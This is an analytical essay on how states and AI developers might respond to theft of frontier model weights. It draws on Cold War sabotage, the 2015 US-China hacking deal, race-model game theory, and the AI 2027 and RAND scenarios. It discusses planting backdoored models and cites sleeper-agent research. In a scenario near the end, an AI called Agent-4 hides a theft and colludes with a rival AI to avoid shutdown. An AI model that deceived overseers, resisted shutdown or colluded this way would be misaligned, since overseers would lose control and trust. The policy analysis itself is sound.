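The best-known story about the affair comes from a 2004 memoir by Thomas Reed, a former Air Force secretary who had worked with Weiss at the White House. Reed claimed that the CIA had planted sabotaged software in the controls of a Siberian gas pipeline, causing a three-kiloton explosion in 1982 that American satellites could see. A retired KGB officer from the region replied that the only pipeline explosion he knew of that year came from poor construction, hurt nobody and took a day to repair. No Soviet or American document confirming Reed's account has appeared.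 The timing is also tight, since Casey heard the proposal in January, and the CIA would have had to build the software, get the KGB to steal it and have Soviet engineers install it within months. Reed's story is too poorly supported to use as evidence of what sabotage can achieve.

In their September advisory on distillation, the security agencies proposed a mild version of Weiss's idea, advising American companies to alter their answers to suspected copiers without telling them. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists methods that include varying answers, showing less reasoning, and quietly sending the suspect to a weaker model. The agencies also warned that the Chinese companies had sophisticated quality checks to detect such tricks. As in Weiss's plan, the tactic is useful even if discovered, because a copier who suspects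 doctored answers has to check all of them.

A developer that expected a theft could go further and leave a doctored model where an intruder would find it. The fault would have to be well hidden, because the thief could compare the stolen copy's answers with those of the public service. Hiding such a fault seems possible. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained models that wrote safe code when told the year was 2023 and code with security holes when told it was 2024, and standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

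But the CIA had Vetrov's list, while a developer would have to guess which files the thief wanted, and the thief could still take the real weights from elsewhere in the network. Sabotaging a model would also be more dangerous than sabotaging a turbine. A faulty turbine fails where it is installed, but a thief might use a doctored model to train its successors or give it control of important systems, and neither side could predict how the hidden fault would develop. If the main worry about an AI race is an accident with a powerful model, planting faults in a rival's models makes that accident more likely.

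Even so, the affair is the clearest case of a victim responding to theft by slowing the thief down. Reagan did not announce the discovery, and Weiss credits the operation with damaging Soviet industry for years. Slowing the thief down would ease a race, at least for a time, whereas a developer that skipped its safety tests would intensify it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some writers want governments to threaten sabotage openly. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a doctrine called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

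"Superintelligence Strategy" (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states would sabotage a rival's project to build an AI far more capable than any human, because the rival could dominate them if it kept control of the system and would endanger everyone if it lost control. The expectation of sabotage should deter each state from trying to build such a system first. The paper describes a ladder of actions that starts with spying and moves to covert interference with training runs, then to open cyberattacks on power or cooling systems, and finally to missile strikes on data centres. It argues that the major powers are already in this position because AI projects are hard to protect. It recommends that states agree on the steps of the ladder, build data centres far from cities and accept some inspection.

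MAIM is meant to prevent a bid for dominance and does not prescribe a punishment for theft, but a theft could still trigger it. If China stole a model that could automate AI research and began using it on a large scale, American leaders might see the start of such a bid and threaten the data centres involved. Sabotage could slow a thief that used the model for research, but it could hardly stop one that used it for hacking. Large-scale research would need a large cluster, and satellites can find a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which draws roughly 150 megawatts, enough for a small city. Hacking could need far fewer chips. One copy of a two-terabyte model fits on 25, which use about as much power as 30 American homes.

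Several critics doubt that states would know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in 2025 that outward signs, such as the number of chips or the size of a data centre, reveal little about how close a laboratory is to a breakthrough. DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials even though they were watching Chinese AI closely. A state could therefore act too late or attack an ordinary project by mistake.

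Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, challenged the nuclear comparison. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of responding to an obvious attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike first, based on intelligence about what a rival may be about to achieve. The damage might also be temporary. A laboratory with backups of its weights and chips in several places could resume work, and it would now be sure that its rival was an enemy.

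Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence has often worked without an exact red line, because a rival that doesn't know where the line is has reason to stay well away from it. They also think an attempt to fully automate AI research would be hard to hide from a determined intelligence service, because it would need many chips and many people would know about it. More broadly, they argue that states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone writes a doctrine, so it is better for them to discuss the rules beforehand.

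That last point is persuasive, but the reply about intelligence depends on good spying, which a lockdown after a theft could prevent. If the lockdown succeeded, Chinese leaders would see less of what American laboratories were doing. They would have to judge from the outside whether a bid for dominance had begun, and they might assume the worst. The theft might calm them for a while, because a state that holds a copy of its rival's best model has less to fear from that rival, but hardly any American official would accept that as a reason to tolerate spying.

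In 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in a preventive attack on its nuclear programme. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later found that Iraq had been hesitant to pursue a weapon before the raid, and that Saddam Hussein responded by starting a secret programme with much more support. A strike on a Chinese data centre could have a similar effect, and unlike Iraq, China already has nuclear weapons.

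### How often cyber operations escalate

Spying, theft and minor sabotage between rival states very rarely lead to military force. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness collected the known cyber incidents between rival countries from 2001 to 2011. Only 20 of the 126 pairs of rivals had used cyber operations against each other, and most incidents did little damage. Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov found that even during the fighting in Ukraine from 2014 to 2016, cyberattacks had no discernible effect on the violence.

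People also seem to judge cyberattacks less harshly than other attacks. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed Americans about how their country should respond to attacks that did the same damage by different means. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with force against cyberattacks. Schneider also reviewed several years of war games at the Naval War College, in which officials and experts played out crises between major powers. Players generally held back their own cyber weapons until conventional fighting had begun, and often did little when the other side used such weapons. However, players in war games know that nobody will really be hurt, which may make their choices a poor guide to a real crisis. Exercises about AI, such as RAND's Cyber Surprise, have the same weakness.

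Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan attribute the pattern to the nature of cyberweapons. A serious cyberattack needs access to the target, which can take months or years to get, so a government that wants to retaliate immediately may not have an attack ready. The effects are uncertain and often reversible. Using secret access to a network also tends to reveal it, and spies would rather keep it. A state that discovered a theft of weights would face all of these problems. American agencies could attack a Chinese data centre's power supply soon after a theft only if they already had access to its systems.

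These findings apply better to the theft than to a forceful response to it. Almost all the incidents in the data are spying, vandalism or temporary disruption, and none involved something that either side believed could decide which of them would dominate. The data also include only incidents that became public.

Stuxnet is the closest known precedent for sabotaging a rival's strategic technology. The worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant before its discovery in 2010. Iran did not respond with force, but American officials blamed it for later cyberattacks that disrupted the websites of American banks and erased data on some 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. Iran also kept enriching uranium, and by 2013 it had about twice as many centrifuges installed as in 2010.

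## Could the discovery lead to talks between the rivals?

The United States and Iran negotiated despite Stuxnet and the attacks that followed it. In July 2015 Iran accepted international inspections and limits on its uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief. Two months later Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced an agreement on hacking. That agreement is the best precedent for talks between a state that has lost secrets and the state it blames, though it covered trade secrets in general and came years before the theft of model weights became a concern.

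### The agreement of September 2015

American companies had complained for years that Chinese hackers were stealing their designs and negotiating plans. In May 2014, US prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers. China denied the accusations and suspended a cybersecurity working group that the two governments had set up the year before, so the first effect of the charges was to halt existing talks.

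The pressure grew in 2015. In April Obama signed an order that let the Treasury freeze the assets of foreign hackers, and of companies that knowingly profited from stolen trade secrets. In June his government revealed the break-in at the Office of Personnel Management, where intruders had taken the security clearance files. At the end of August the Washington Post reported that officials were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies. Xi was due in Washington for a state visit in September, and Scott Walker, then a Republican presidential candidate, urged Obama to cancel it.

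About two weeks before the visit, Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's security chief, to Washington for several days of talks, presumably to keep sanctions from spoiling the trip. On 25 September the two presidents announced that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, to hold ministerial meetings on cybercrime twice a year, and to open a hotline for disputes.

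Neither side had to admit anything, and Xi did not concede that his officers had stolen trade secrets. Obama did not give up American spying, because the promise left both governments free to steal each other's military and political secrets. The agreement did not cover the theft of the clearance files, although that theft had helped to bring it about.

The best-known measurement of the agreement's effect is in *Red Line Drawn*, a June 2016 report by the security firm FireEye. FireEye tracked 72 groups that it believed worked from China or for the Chinese state, and counted 262 successful break-ins since early 2013, 182 of them in the United States. Break-ins had fallen by about 90 per cent in two years. But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, and was steepest in the summer before it. FireEye also pointed to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, the publicity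 about Chinese hacking and the American government's threats as factors. It saw 13 groups still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement.

Other evidence suggests the agreement had less effect. CrowdStrike, another security firm, reported in October 2015 that hackers linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven of its customers, all technology or drug companies, within about three weeks of the announcement. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of what it had promised. A month later American prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers with working with the Ministry of State Security to break into firms that manage other companies' networks, and the Justice Department called this a violation of the commitment. According to the indictment, that campaign began around 2014, so it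 was running throughout the period in which FireEye saw break-ins collapse.

FireEye could count only the intrusions that somebody had found, and some of the fall may reflect stealthier hacking as the ministry took over work from the army, but a drop of 90 per cent is too large to dismiss. The threat of sanctions and Xi's own reforms probably gave American companies two or three quieter years, and the agreement formalised a change that had already begun.

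Two or three years with fewer break-ins would help AI developers a great deal, because their lead over Chinese laboratories is usually well under a year. But in 2015 the victims were hundreds of companies with many secrets each, so fewer break-ins meant fewer losses. A thief needs only one successful break-in to copy a frontier model, and a 90 per cent fall in attempts would protect a single developer much less if the remaining attempts came from the ministry's best hackers.

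A new agreement that covered weights would also require the United States to give up more. Obama gave up little in 2015, since American officials said their agencies did not steal for companies anyway. But American agencies have military reasons to spy on Chinese AI laboratories, and the deterrence that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend depends on that spying. A president might promise not to hand stolen weights to OpenAI, but would be unlikely to promise that the NSA would never copy DeepSeek's.

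### Why a theft might help

The 2015 agreement was about theft. Talks after the theft of a frontier model could also cover how fast each side develops AI, and losing its lead could make the victim more willing to bargain on that.

A developer whose lead falls from nine months to two can no longer pause alone for three months of safety work without falling behind its rival. If both sides paused for three months, it could do that work and keep its two-month lead. The theft therefore makes a joint slowdown, which the developer did not need before, the only safe way to finish its tests.

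The state behind the theft might also find a slowdown more attractive. A state that is nine months behind has little reason to accept a freeze that locks in its disadvantage, but it could accept one after nearly catching up. China has far fewer chips, so it would expect to fall behind again if the race continued.

The nuclear arms race offers some support for this. The United States and the Soviet Union began talks on limiting strategic weapons in November 1969, when the Soviet Union had about as many land-based long-range missiles as the United States. They signed the first agreements in 1972, by which time both could also count each other's missile silos from satellites. But parity had taken 20 years, and both countries had built enormous arsenals in the meantime.

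The two sides would also be running the same model, with the same faults. If the developer had found that its model sometimes deceived the people supervising it, the thief's engineers would need to know, and the developer would give away little by telling them because they already had the weights. The developer would have a selfish reason to warn them, since an accident with the stolen copy could harm its own country.

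*In which worlds would AI Control*, a forum discussion about whether safety methods are of any use once a model has been stolen, contains a similar argument. One reply describes a scenario in which China steals a model and uses it heavily. The victim and China then coordinate a slowdown, and both take enough precautions to keep their copies from escaping. The victim uses the time to have its own copies work on better safety methods. China wouldn't have to be especially careful, because even delaying an escape would help. The reply presents coordination as a way to make the best of a situation much worse than one without a theft. It doesn't explain how either side would persuade the other to keep its word.

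### Why it might not

A government that lost a model might refuse to talk. After Fuchs was exposed, Truman said the new bombs did not call for a fresh approach to Moscow, and a president who proposed a joint slowdown with the thief would be accused of rewarding theft. The Democrats who take over Congress in January have promised to investigate AI companies, and few of them would pass up the chance to investigate a public theft. Trump may be freer than most presidents to ignore this pressure, since he has already delayed blacklisting Chinese companies to protect his relationship with Xi, but his successor may not have that freedom.

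The thief may not want to talk either. It would already have the model and would deny stealing it. Under the 2015 formula, both sides make promises about the future and nobody confesses, but that would not help if the thief preferred to use its advantage while it lasted. The victim may expect its larger supply of chips to restore its lead within a year. That supply would make China willing to freeze the race, but it would also make the United States want to continue it.

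Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give a more general reason for doubt. They model two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing is worth 0 if the winner takes everything.

Suppose the two states are level, a state that races always beats one that pauses, and a safe win is worth 1. (This is simpler than Roussel and colleagues' model, in which the winner depends partly on chance.) If both pause, each has an even chance of winning, worth 0.5. A state that breaks the pause is certain to win and has an 85 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. It therefore gains by breaking the pause unless a catastrophe would be more than 2.3 times as bad as a safe win is good. If losing were still worth 0.3, that threshold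 would fall to 1.3. A state so far ahead that it would win even while pausing has no reason to break the pause. Roussel and colleagues find that the incentive to race is strongest when the two sides are nearly level, as they would be after a theft.

They also find that both states will pause if they are frightened enough of losing control of AI. Much depends on whether discovering a theft frightens leaders more than it tempts them. News that a rival holds a dangerous model and doesn't know its faults might frighten them enough, but in 1950 American officials responded to a similar fright by asking for a bigger programme.

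### Checking that the other side has stopped

The parties to the 2015 agreement could tell roughly whether it was working, because hacking victims and the firms they hired kept finding intruders. A slowdown would be harder to verify because a breach would have no victims to report it. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show whether its computers are training a new model or serving customers, so inspectors would need access to the chips or their records. No one could check a promise to delete the stolen weights, since a copy could be kept on a few disks in a safe.

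The theft would make an agreement more valuable, but also more dangerous for the victim to sign, because losing its lead would leave it more exposed to cheating. If both sides agreed to stop and the rival secretly carried on for six months at the victim's old pace before anyone noticed, a developer that had been nine months ahead would still be three months ahead, while one that had been two months ahead would be four months behind.

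*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this problem with two developers who can each keep to a safe pace or race. Each keeps to the safe pace because the other would start racing if it discovered a breach of that pace. If discovery takes any time at all, one possible equilibrium is for both to race from the start, and slower discovery makes a shared safe pace harder to sustain. The paper proposes making the abilities of unreleased models public so that breaches are discovered sooner. After a theft, governments would probably impose a lockdown, which would hide this information.

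In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask how much trust two rivals need before either will stop advancing. In their model, two equally advanced developers keep improving their technology. Each improvement earns a developer more, partly at its rival's expense, but may set off a disaster that permanently ends both developers' profits. A developer that stops keeps earning from what it has already built but cannot start again. A disaster can happen only while at least one developer is still advancing. They write about companies, but add in a footnote that the model may also apply to the United States and China.

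If each developer sees immediately when the other stops and knows that the other is rational, the race ends once the danger of continuing outweighs the profit. Whoever stops first can count on the other to follow. The race can continue past that point when news travels slowly and each side suspects that its rival will never stop.

The table applies the paper's formulas to the numbers in its main example. If the race continues, disaster occurs after one unit of time on average, and a stop goes unnoticed for two units on average.

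| Chance each side gives that the other is willing to stop | Result in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Neither ever stops, and disaster is certain |
| 9% to 17% | Either both stop at once or both race for ever |
| Above 17% | Stopping first can pay; at 50%, two willing rivals race for ever at most 4% of the time |

The percentages are low because disaster is close in this example, and a safe stop is worth 8.5 times as much as racing on. If the danger were 40 per cent lower, the minimum trust at which either side might stop would rise from 9 to 38 per cent. Leaders who consider the risk modest therefore need much more trust to stop than leaders who are frightened.

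A discovered theft would presumably lower the victim's trust. If it cut American officials' estimate of the chance that China would ever stop from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, a stop that had been worth trying would become pointless in this model. The theft is weak evidence about whether China would stop, because a government that would gladly stop if its rival did would still want the rival's AI in the meantime. But officials who had just lost their most valuable secret would probably not make this distinction, and the model depends on what they believe.

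Faster news doesn't always help. Suppose that each side gives the other only about one chance in twelve of being willing to stop.

- If a stop goes unnoticed for more than 2.3 units on average, the two can still agree to stop on a set date. A developer that carried on in order to check on its rival would run the risk of disaster for too long.
- If the delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, checking becomes cheap enough that each side prefers to carry on until it sees the other stop, and neither does.
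- If the delay is shorter than about 0.6 units, stopping first pays, because a willing rival soon follows.

On this reasoning, two governments with little trust could do worse with a few satellites and a hotline than with no monitoring at all, and would need near-permanent inspection to do better. This result holds only for a range of low trust and assumes that a stop is permanent, but real developers can restart. Fudenberg and Koh expect this to change the result in both directions, since the threat to resume can sustain an early stop but can also prolong a race past the point where it should end.

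Spying also affects the delay. A thief who still has access to the developer's network can see whether the developer has stopped, while the developer may have no similar way to check on the thief. The developer would have good reasons to lock down its network, but doing so would end that access and make its promise to stop harder for the thief to believe.

### The American-Chinese dialogue of 2026

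The two governments began talking about AI this year without any announced theft of weights. Trump and Xi discussed AI safeguards in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026), written before their second meeting. Officials talked about distillation in Chengdu in July. In September, during trade negotiations, they held what China's commerce ministry called the first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

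On 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel through which the United States and China could contact each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, quotes both governments' versions. The US government promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese government put it in November. Neither quoted passage defines an incident. A government could use the channel to warn a rival about a fault in a stolen model, but doing so would reveal that it knew who had the copy.

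According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads for the American side, said on 10 November that the presidents' next meeting would advance the dialogue. He also said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Sharing test methods would be a modest first step toward the checks that a slowdown needs, because each side would learn how the other decides that a model is dangerous.

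Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI and said AI must always remain under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

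The presidents discussed AI within the deadline, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue, or any exchange of testing methods, by early December. Whether the November exchange took place therefore depends on whether the presidents' discussion counts as one.

Trump's position is unclear. In a speech in Shenzhen on the day of the meeting, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). At a press conference in Washington the next day, he said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them. He also said there that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to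 Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026) quotes Bessent calling the American laboratories "our shield" and saying that they must keep their lead. A government that sees its lead as its main protection is prepared to discuss accidents and military rules but has little interest in discussing the pace of development.

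Theft has also been kept out of the conversation. The published accounts of the Shenzhen meeting appear to mention neither stolen weights nor distillation. Bessent said that the suspected spying around Jensen Huang did not come up either, and according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Trump had said earlier that he did not raise it with Xi. The two presidents could evidently keep talking despite a spying scandal by ignoring it. The theft of a leading model would be harder to ignore because it would directly affect the lead that Bessent wants to protect.

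Obama took the other course in 2015, when he put the theft at the centre of Xi's visit, threatened sanctions and got a specific promise. Trump has a similar opportunity in December, when he expects to see Xi again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami. But his government has named six Chinese companies over distillation and sanctioned none of them for it, so a new threat would carry less weight than Obama's did.

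## What happens when officials and forecasters play a theft out?

Forecasters and officials have both played out the theft of a frontier model. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, China steals the leading American model. The company speeds up its work, the White House tightens control over it, the president orders cyberattacks on China, and American officials ignore Chinese offers to negotiate. RAND's exercises have no fixed ending, so the players, some of them senior officials, have to agree on what to advise the president.

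### The plot of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They chose 2027 because they thought it was the most likely year for AI to overtake people. Their median dates were later, and in July 2025 they pushed the forecast back by another year and a half.

AI 2027 uses two fictional companies, the American leader OpenBrain and its Chinese rival DeepCent, to avoid singling out a real one. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind, and China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and improve its security. China's leaders can take the current model, Agent-1, or wait for a better one and risk being too late, and they decide to wait. In January 2027 OpenBrain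 has Agent-2, which triples the speed at which the company improves its methods.

OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the government in February. A White House staffer lists the president's options, from doing nothing to nationalising the company, and the president settles for stricter security terms in a defence contract. Before they take effect, Chinese attackers use an employee's credentials to take control of about 25 servers. Each server sends out about 4 per cent of a three-terabyte file, and the attackers have the whole model in under two hours. An AI agent monitoring network traffic detects the transfer, and OpenBrain tells the White House about the theft, which shows unmistakable signs of a state operation.

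These thieves value speed over secrecy because OpenBrain replaces its best model every few months, so a file that took four months to copy would be out of date when it arrived. If AI progress becomes that fast, thieves will have more reason to steal weights quickly, and victims will be more likely to find out immediately.

The White House then puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team. According to notes by Kokotajlo and Lifland, OpenBrain closes most of its external connections but keeps the fast links between the data centres that train its models, since slowing those would slow its research too much. The president authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little immediate damage because China has already moved 40 per cent of its AI computing power to a guarded site without outside connections. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

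The lockdown gets stricter in May, when the government requires security clearances for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models. The company sidelines or dismisses some foreigners, some people with suspect political views, and some who sympathise with AI safety concerns, the last group because it fears they might become whistleblowers. Measures meant to stop spies therefore also remove some of the people most likely to object to a dangerous model.

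By August DeepCent is two months behind. In September OpenBrain's safety team finds evidence that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company, and asks managers to stop using it. The managers hesitate because a pause could let China take the lead. A whistleblower leaks the evidence in October, and the government sets up a joint committee of officials and company managers to oversee OpenBrain.

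AI 2027 splits into two endings at this point. In the racing ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. China, now three months behind, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, and OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" The AI eventually kills everyone. In the other ending, the United States combines its leading AI projects, brings in outside safety researchers and switches to models whose reasoning people can read. Kokotajlo and his co-authors prefer this to racing but don't recommend all of it as a plan. Both endings follow the same theft, so in their view the theft adds pressure to race but doesn't make a race inevitable.

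A summary of *AI 2027* lists the theft among the causes of that pressure, because the theft shortens the American lead. In July, OpenBrain's American competitors have only just come close to what it had in January, so they are about six months behind. DeepCent would have been about as far behind if it had kept its old place. The theft puts this Chinese rival much closer than any American one, and managers who might have had six months to examine Agent-4 believe they have two.

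DeepCent gets closer to OpenBrain in time but falls further behind in ability. In early 2026 OpenBrain makes a month and a half of ordinary progress on methods every month, so a six-month lead is worth about nine months of research at normal speed. Between June and August 2027 it works at 10 to 25 times normal speed, so a two-month lead is worth 20 to 50 months. A short pause would therefore have been less risky than the managers thought, if DeepCent could not speed up enough to take advantage of it.

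### What the security forecast assumes

Romeo Dean, another co-author, worked out the security side of the story in a supplement, *Security Forecast* (2025), which gives figures for each stage of the racing ending.

| | December 2026 | April 2027 | August 2027 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's research speed (1 = without AI) | 2 | 5 | 25 | 1,000 |
| DeepCent's research speed | 1.5 | 4 | 10 | 200 |
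| OpenBrain staff with access to its main secrets | 2,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Of these, staff leaking to China | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Slowdown of DeepCent from American sabotage | 2% | 3% | 10% | 40% |
| Slowdown of OpenBrain from Chinese sabotage | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |

In the scenario, the direct effect of the theft is to give DeepCent a large boost that lasts a few months. DeepCent's speed more than doubles between December and April, largely because it has Agent-2. OpenBrain's speed also more than doubles, and its larger supply of chips then lets it pull away.

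Dean assumes that the American government would find out about a theft within a month. Ten people at a workshop in January 2025 gave that a 46.9 per cent chance, but Dean raised the estimate because officials in the scenario are watching AI closely. If discovery took as long as it typically did in Mandiant's spying cases, the government would find out in June. OpenBrain would by then be using a much better model, and the president would be deciding how to respond to the theft of an old one.

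Dean also estimates that OpenBrain, starting from about SL3, would need roughly 12 months to protect its weights from the most capable states, even if this were the government's top priority. The same ten people gave only a 32.8 per cent chance that officials who learned of a theft would intervene urgently enough to reach SL5 within six months. In an earlier poll of 27 people at a security workshop in Berkeley, 15 disagreed that a budget above $100 billion could achieve SL5 in six months. In the scenario, OpenBrain reaches that level in December 2027, two months after the committee votes on Agent-4. A lockdown that begins with a theft may therefore finish only after the decisions it was supposed to protect have been made.

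The cuts in staff access apply to OpenBrain's methods, which are harder to protect than its weights. Dean expects the number of people who can see the most important recent secrets to fall from 2,000 to about 100. Even a vetted group might contain a spy. The workshop participants estimated a 51 per cent chance that at least one of 200 top researchers in an American government project would be a spy or coerced, and about a 32 per cent chance for a Chinese project.

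In this story, OpenBrain loses little by excluding 95 per cent of these people because its AI does most of the research. A company whose progress still depended on human researchers would lose far more from the same lockdown, and so have more reason to resist it.

Judging by the sabotage figures, early retaliation would achieve little. American attacks slow DeepCent by only 3 per cent two months after the theft and 10 per cent after six. The slowdown reaches 40 per cent in December, when OpenBrain's AI is far better at hacking. DeepCent then works at 200 times normal speed instead of 333.

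By December 2026, several of the scenario's starting conditions looked accurate. Kokotajlo and Lifland put China's stock at 3 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, close to ChinaTalk's estimate. Dean expected the leading American company to be slightly above level 3 at the end of the year, close to the grade that the Financial Times reported for OpenAI and Anthropic. The six-month gap also falls within the range that testers have measured. But no American company has the commanding lead that OpenBrain has in the scenario, and the Chinese government has not merged DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI into one project. The forecasters consider their predictions up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the later ones, which include the theft and the response to it.

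### Why China steals only once

Kokotajlo and Lifland's main explanation for why China doesn't also steal the next model, Agent-3, is the size of its file. It is about ten terabytes, and OpenBrain closes many of its fast connections after the first theft, so another theft of the same kind would take more than three months. A bigger operation might still succeed, but American intelligence agencies are confident they would see China preparing for it. One of the two writers later called the choice to include only one theft a toss-up. He added that China is only two or three months behind after the first theft, so it has less to gain from a second, which would be much harder.

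Dean's own figures seem to weaken the defence based on file size. In them, the best model's file shrinks from ten terabytes in April to five in December as training methods improve. If ten terabytes take three months to copy out, five take about six weeks. One researcher who commented on the scenario before publication now thinks China would probably have stolen a later model too, partly because developers have moved towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning.

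Critics also point out that China could learn much of what it wants through distillation, without stealing the weights again, and the distillation dispute of 2026 supports this. The objection applies less to the models that matter most in the story, because OpenBrain keeps Agent-3 and Agent-4 to itself. It sells only a smaller version, starting in July 2027, so for most of the year nobody can distil its best work by posing as a customer.

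The scenario assumes a single theft and makes a second one unlikely. This gives OpenBrain a lead that it can hope to keep, and therefore a stronger reason to race.

### A later scenario with a theft nobody notices

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (early 2026) varies its earlier scenario to include two thefts, one discovered and one not. OpenBrain has two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, which are a month behind it. DeepCent is more than six months behind until China steals Agent-2, which DeepCent adapts and renames Deep-1.

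The White House responds by adding military and intelligence staff to the security teams of all three American companies and tightening their contracts. The companies comply but still focus mainly on building better models, because any that slowed down would lose to the other two. The theft hardly changes their pace, since each one's American rivals were already closer than China. This fits the Oxford model of AI races, in which a leader responds only to its nearest competitor.

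The second theft happens in October. Agent-4 has its own goals and helps run OpenBrain's security. It suspects that the company may shut it down, so it lets the next Chinese attempt succeed and hides the evidence. DeepCent's engineers tell Deep-1 to be careful with the copy in case of American trickery. Gus Weiss hoped to create this kind of distrust among Soviet officials in the 1980s. Deep-1 has its own goals, however, and secretly joins forces with Agent-4.

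Later that month, American tests suggest that Agent-4 is probably dangerous, and the president orders OpenBrain to switch it off. The government begins to consider a joint pause with China and funds research on how to verify one. It acts as though it were still ahead, but by early November China has the better model. American intelligence can see that DeepCent has improved enormously in under two months but doesn't know why.

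The president then uses the Defense Production Act to make OpenBrain sell most of its computing power to Elaris, whose model looks more trustworthy. Elaris uses 20 per cent of the combined computing power for safety. In this version, suddenly losing the lead speeds up the American programme, but it also raises the share of safety work above what any company had managed before. NeuroMorph had raised its share from 4 to 9 per cent in the summer. AI Futures Project says that it made the government somewhat more competent than in *AI 2027*, so this part of the outcome partly reflects that choice.

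The law may not allow such a forced sale, since the act no longer includes requisition powers. Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that taking one company's data centres for another would be a "huge political and legal nightmare" if the chief executives resisted.

### RAND's exercises

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations for officials, company leaders, academics and foreign partners. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The published exercises in the center's *Infinite Potential* series last two hours and need no preparation. Between 10 and 16 people play the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players hear about a crisis, discuss options from their fictional staff, and recommend a course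 of action. The facilitator then tells them how the crisis has developed, and they discuss it and make recommendations again.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of Two Moonshots, an exercise in which American and Chinese drives to build AGI compete with each other. Whether players recommended harsh or conciliatory measures depended on how much they thought being first mattered and how dangerous they believed AI to be. A theft would raise both questions. Players who think the first country to build AGI will dominate the other would treat a stolen lead as an emergency, while those who fear AI itself would worry more about how the thief was handling the model and might want to contact the thief.

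Senior American officials, including Clayton and Bessent, have stressed the importance of staying ahead. If officials behave like RAND's players, these views suggest a harsh response. Trump's willingness to soften penalties for the sake of trade suggests a milder one, and a two-hour game about AI can easily leave out such considerations.

In RAND's Cyber Surprise exercise, people playing American officials faced a Chinese lead in AI and favoured acquiring or disrupting the rival's model. Acquiring a closed model without its owner's consent means stealing it, so the players were willing to do what a Chinese thief would have done. A government willing to do this would find it hard to propose a rule against stealing weights. After a theft, it might also try to steal whatever the thief had built with the model.

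Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe four runs of the Robot Insurgency exercise. In the scenario, a huge cyberattack hits the United States, and the government can't tell who is responsible. About a week later, officials learn that uncontrolled AI agents are spreading through computer networks around the world. Players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so they gave high priority to finding out quickly who was behind the attack.

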